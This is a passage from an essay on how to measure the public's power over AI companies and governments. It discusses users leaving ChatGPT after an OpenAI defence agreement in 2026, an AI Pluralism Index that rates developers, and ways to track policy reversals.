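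All these measures should also cover the public's power over companies and governments. In March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the Department of War, Americans were uninstalling ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that many appeared to switch to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. Claude's share of American users rose from 4.4 per cent to nearly 14 per cent in the year to May.

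These departures show that users had a good outside option and that some were willing to take it. They would amount to power over OpenAI only if they changed what the company did, or if it later avoided a similar decision because it expected to lose users again. The pressure may not have been great, since ChatGPT regained its lead in daily downloads on 6 March and its app reached a billion monthly users in May. An assessor could compare how often companies changed course after such protests with how often they did so in similar cases where users stayed.

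*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an AI Pluralism Index for a related purpose. The index rates AI developers on how far the people their systems affect can shape the systems' goals, data, safeguards and use. The ratings cover participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency and accountability, and Mushkani has published pilot results. This is one of the few indices that cover the public's influence on companies. But if a company holds a consultation every month and ignores the answers, the public's M is zero. The ratings would be more convincing if they recorded decisions that companies reversed because of what people told them.

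An assessor could study how often ministers change an unpopular policy after a strike, a court ruling or a lost local election, and whether this happens less often in agencies that need fewer staff. Fewer reversals could mean that the public has become weaker, or that ministers fear the public and avoid unpopular policies in the first place. Interviews with officials about plans they dropped could help to distinguish the two.

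Some of this information will be impossible to recover later. A researcher in 2035 will be able to look up how many chips each company bought in 2026, but not how many engineers, soldiers or officials would have refused an order that year.
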